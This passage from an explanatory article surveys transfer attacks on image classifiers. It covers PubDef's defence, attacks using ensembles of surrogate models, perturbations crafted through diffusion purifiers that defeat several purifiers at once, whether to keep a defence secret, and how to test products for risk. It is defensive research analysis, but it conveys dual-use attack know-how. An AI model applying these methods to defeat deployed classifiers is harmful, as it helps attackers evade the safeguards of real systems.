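PubDef achieves this by giving up protection against other attackers. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero, and an attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding slight random noise to incoming images raises accuracy against the query attack to 75.6%, but lowers accuracy on unattacked images to 92.6%.

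Sitawarin and colleagues also tested ensembles of four surrogates, one from each group. The best of 33 such attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, so it did less damage than the best single surrogate. This is surprising, because four surrogates usually work better than one. Combining them may have gained nothing because PubDef had been trained on all four kinds of model, but the team used plain averaging and left more sophisticated ensemble attacks for future work.

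Larger ensembles might well do better. Two of Yang and colleagues' targets used an older form of the same idea, training on adversarial examples from other, fixed models. Increasing the number of surrogates from four to 20 raised the attack's success on both from below 80% to above 95%. These results don't carry over directly to PubDef, because the attacks had a large perturbation budget of 16/255 and PubDef trains against stronger attacks than the older method did. But they show that a defence of this type can look moderately strong at N = 4 and fail almost completely at N = 20.

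### Thousands of listings, fewer distinct models

Public libraries list thousands of models, but many are versions of one another. People can fine-tune a popular network, compress it or save it at a later stage of training, then upload the result as a new model, although it has most of the original's weaknesses. When Sitawarin and colleagues chose their 24 models, they tried to avoid two with the same architecture or from the same paper.

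A defender, like an attacker, gains more from covering different kinds of model than from adding models of the same kind. PubDef trained on only three or four of those 24 models, with one attack algorithm, yet its accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet, than under the attacks it had trained on. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much. But leaving out one of the four kinds, the source model trained to withstand corruption, lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points.

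Perturbations crafted on adversarially trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24 within each group. If that were the correlation between surrogates' noise, the effective number of surrogates could never exceed about four. This estimate is rough, partly because the average includes different attacks on the same model. Similarity was lower among ordinary models, so a pool of those probably contains more distinct surrogates than a pool of defended ones.

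### Surrogates the defender didn't train on

The PubDef paper warns that a determined attacker could get around the defence by training a private surrogate, perhaps using the target itself to label the images. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests a similar situation in speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public base model on private recordings. Its defence tries to stop attacks on the base model from transferring to the fine-tuned one. The defended system got about 28% of words wrong under attacks from the base model. When the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence on public recordings, the error rate averaged about 45% across four comparisons. Giving the surrogate the target's own training data raised the rate by roughly another 4.5 points in each comparison, so knowing the defence procedure helped the attacker more than having the private data.

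Defences that clean images before classifying them have the same weakness. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, report that a cleaning network trained on attacks from one model becomes much less effective when the attacker uses another. They instead train it on attacks from several source models, switching models after each batch of images and favouring one whose outputs differ from the last one's. They argue that, as with surrogates, the value of adding a source model depends on how much it differs from those already in use.

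A defender can also make the target less like the public models without training on any attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026), a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each training step, improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. The attack was CWA with ten surrogates, so the benefit isn't limited to weak single-model attacks. Zimmer and Karame explain that a lower learning rate makes the target's loss less smooth, so its gradients agree less with those of the surrogates. However, the surrogates had default training settings, and an attacker who trained them with a lower learning rate might regain some of the lost success. Against query attacks, higher learning rates improved robustness instead, by up to 28%.

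### When to hide a defence

A company that has defended its model must also decide whether to say so. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game. The defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker crafts images on either an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker tries to maximize the number of images the target misclassifies, and the defender tries to minimize it. Both sides in effect choose at the same time if the defender keeps its choice secret, but the attacker chooses second if the defender announces it.

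The team added the results of its tests on public models. Under one attack, VNI-FGSM, the ImageNet target models misclassified the following shares of images.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can lower the average error rate by about 0.3 points, to 36.1%, by choosing at random with a 21.5% chance of deploying the ordinary model. Both surrogates then produce the same average error rate, so the attacker can't gain by choosing one over the other. Secrecy helps only when the defender's better choice depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. If a defended model were better against both, the defender would always use it, and keeping that secret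 wouldn't lower the error rate.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, the defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points by announcing the choice in 11 of 18 cases, and lost nothing in the others. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but these effects are tiny.

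Most of them also come from mistakes the models make on unaltered images. The defended ImageNet models' error rate on these images is about four percentage points higher than the ordinary models'. If we subtract each group's error rate on unaltered images from the table's second row, the attack adds 8.1 points on defended targets and 10.6 on ordinary ones. The defended model therefore resists the attack better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, and the reason to mix in an ordinary model is its higher accuracy on unaltered images. The same subtraction removes the benefit of secrecy in seven of the 11 cases.

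Access to defended surrogates mattered much more than knowing the defender's choice. Without them, the error rate an attacker caused would have been 12.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points lower on ImageNet. The game makes the attacker choose one kind of surrogate, but mixed ensembles have worked well against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. An attacker who combines both kinds may therefore have little need to know which kind of model the defender chose.

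### Defences that fail together

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain more by varying their defences, especially if attacks on one don't transfer to another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026; a different team from the one behind the 2026 benchmark) tested whether breaking one defence also breaks others of the same type, and showed that it often does.

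The clearest result concerns purifiers, defences that clean an image before the model processes it. The eight purifiers tested ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded about 16% of the time on average, with a perturbation limit of ε = 4/255. When the attack images were crafted through one fast diffusion purifier, average success across all eight rose to about 79%, ranging from 58% to 96%.

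The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Images crafted through the fast diffusion purifier fooled the classifier behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for those crafted through a simple averaging filter. Crafting images through a weak purifier isn't enough, because the perturbation has to survive the strongest purifier it will be put through.

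These figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the surrogate and target systems used the same classifier. The team fixed the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier, but an attacker would usually have to guess the classifier too.

Adversarially trained models shared weaknesses to a lesser extent. A simple attack transferred between four such classifiers 5.8% of the time on average at the same budget, and images crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Attacks transferred between adversarially trained image encoders in a vision-language model 6% to 12% of the time. Even white-box attacks on those encoders succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, so in some pairings transferred attacks succeeded nearly as often as attacks with full access.

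A company that randomly switches between purifiers may therefore gain little if one perturbation defeats them all. Combining different types of defence might work better, but the team didn't test whether attacks transfer between types. It also allowed only one surrogate per attack, so it didn't measure how much an ensemble of purifiers would help an attacker.

### Measuring risk with a few surrogates

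Companies increasingly have to show regulators how vulnerable their products are, but they can't test every attack from every public model. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a product with a few surrogates, some similar to it and some different. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal activations on the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating 0.55 or more as similar and 0.35 or less as different. They recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one of each type. The company would then estimate the overall risk by regression.

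The proposal contains no experiments, but the evidence on surrogate choice supports part of it. Attacks usually transfer best from related models, so a test without a similar surrogate could badly underestimate the risk. Including dissimilar surrogates as well helps in case the similarity measure is poor. A good measure would have to capture training as well as architecture, since attacks transferred weakly between the ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which share an architecture. It is unclear whether CKA does this well enough.

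The main weakness is that testing with a few surrogates can't show what an attacker with many could do. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a company that tested Swin-B with only four surrogates would have missed more than a third of the attacks that succeeded with 20. Testing surrogates one at a time could miss even more, and averaging their results would make the product look safer each time the company added a poorly matched model.

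A better test would keep the mix of similar and different surrogates but also attack them together, using several ensemble sizes and more than one algorithm. If the success rate is still rising at the largest size, the company can't treat that success rate as the limit of its risk.

### What openness gives each side

Public models help attackers. Without them, an attacker would have to train each surrogate, and few would have the resources to train dozens. Publishing defended models also helps attackers, because these models make better surrogates for defended targets. *Defense That Attacks* describes this as a risk to the wider ecosystem of AI models, although its researchers released all their models so that others could study the problem.

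The same models let defenders measure their vulnerability before an attacker exploits it. PubDef depends on public source models, and researchers found the shared weakness of purifiers by testing public ones offline. Defenders can also run the attack on the real target as often as they like and see how success changes with N, while an attacker who can't query the target has to guess which surrogates will work.

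This advantage lasts only while the defender keeps testing. A company can't recall a model that someone else has published, and attacks built on a new kind of public model may defeat a defence trained on the old ones. The risk from one more release depends on what is already available. If dozens of convolutional classifiers are already public, another adds little, but the first public model that closely resembles a private system could help an attacker more than all of them.
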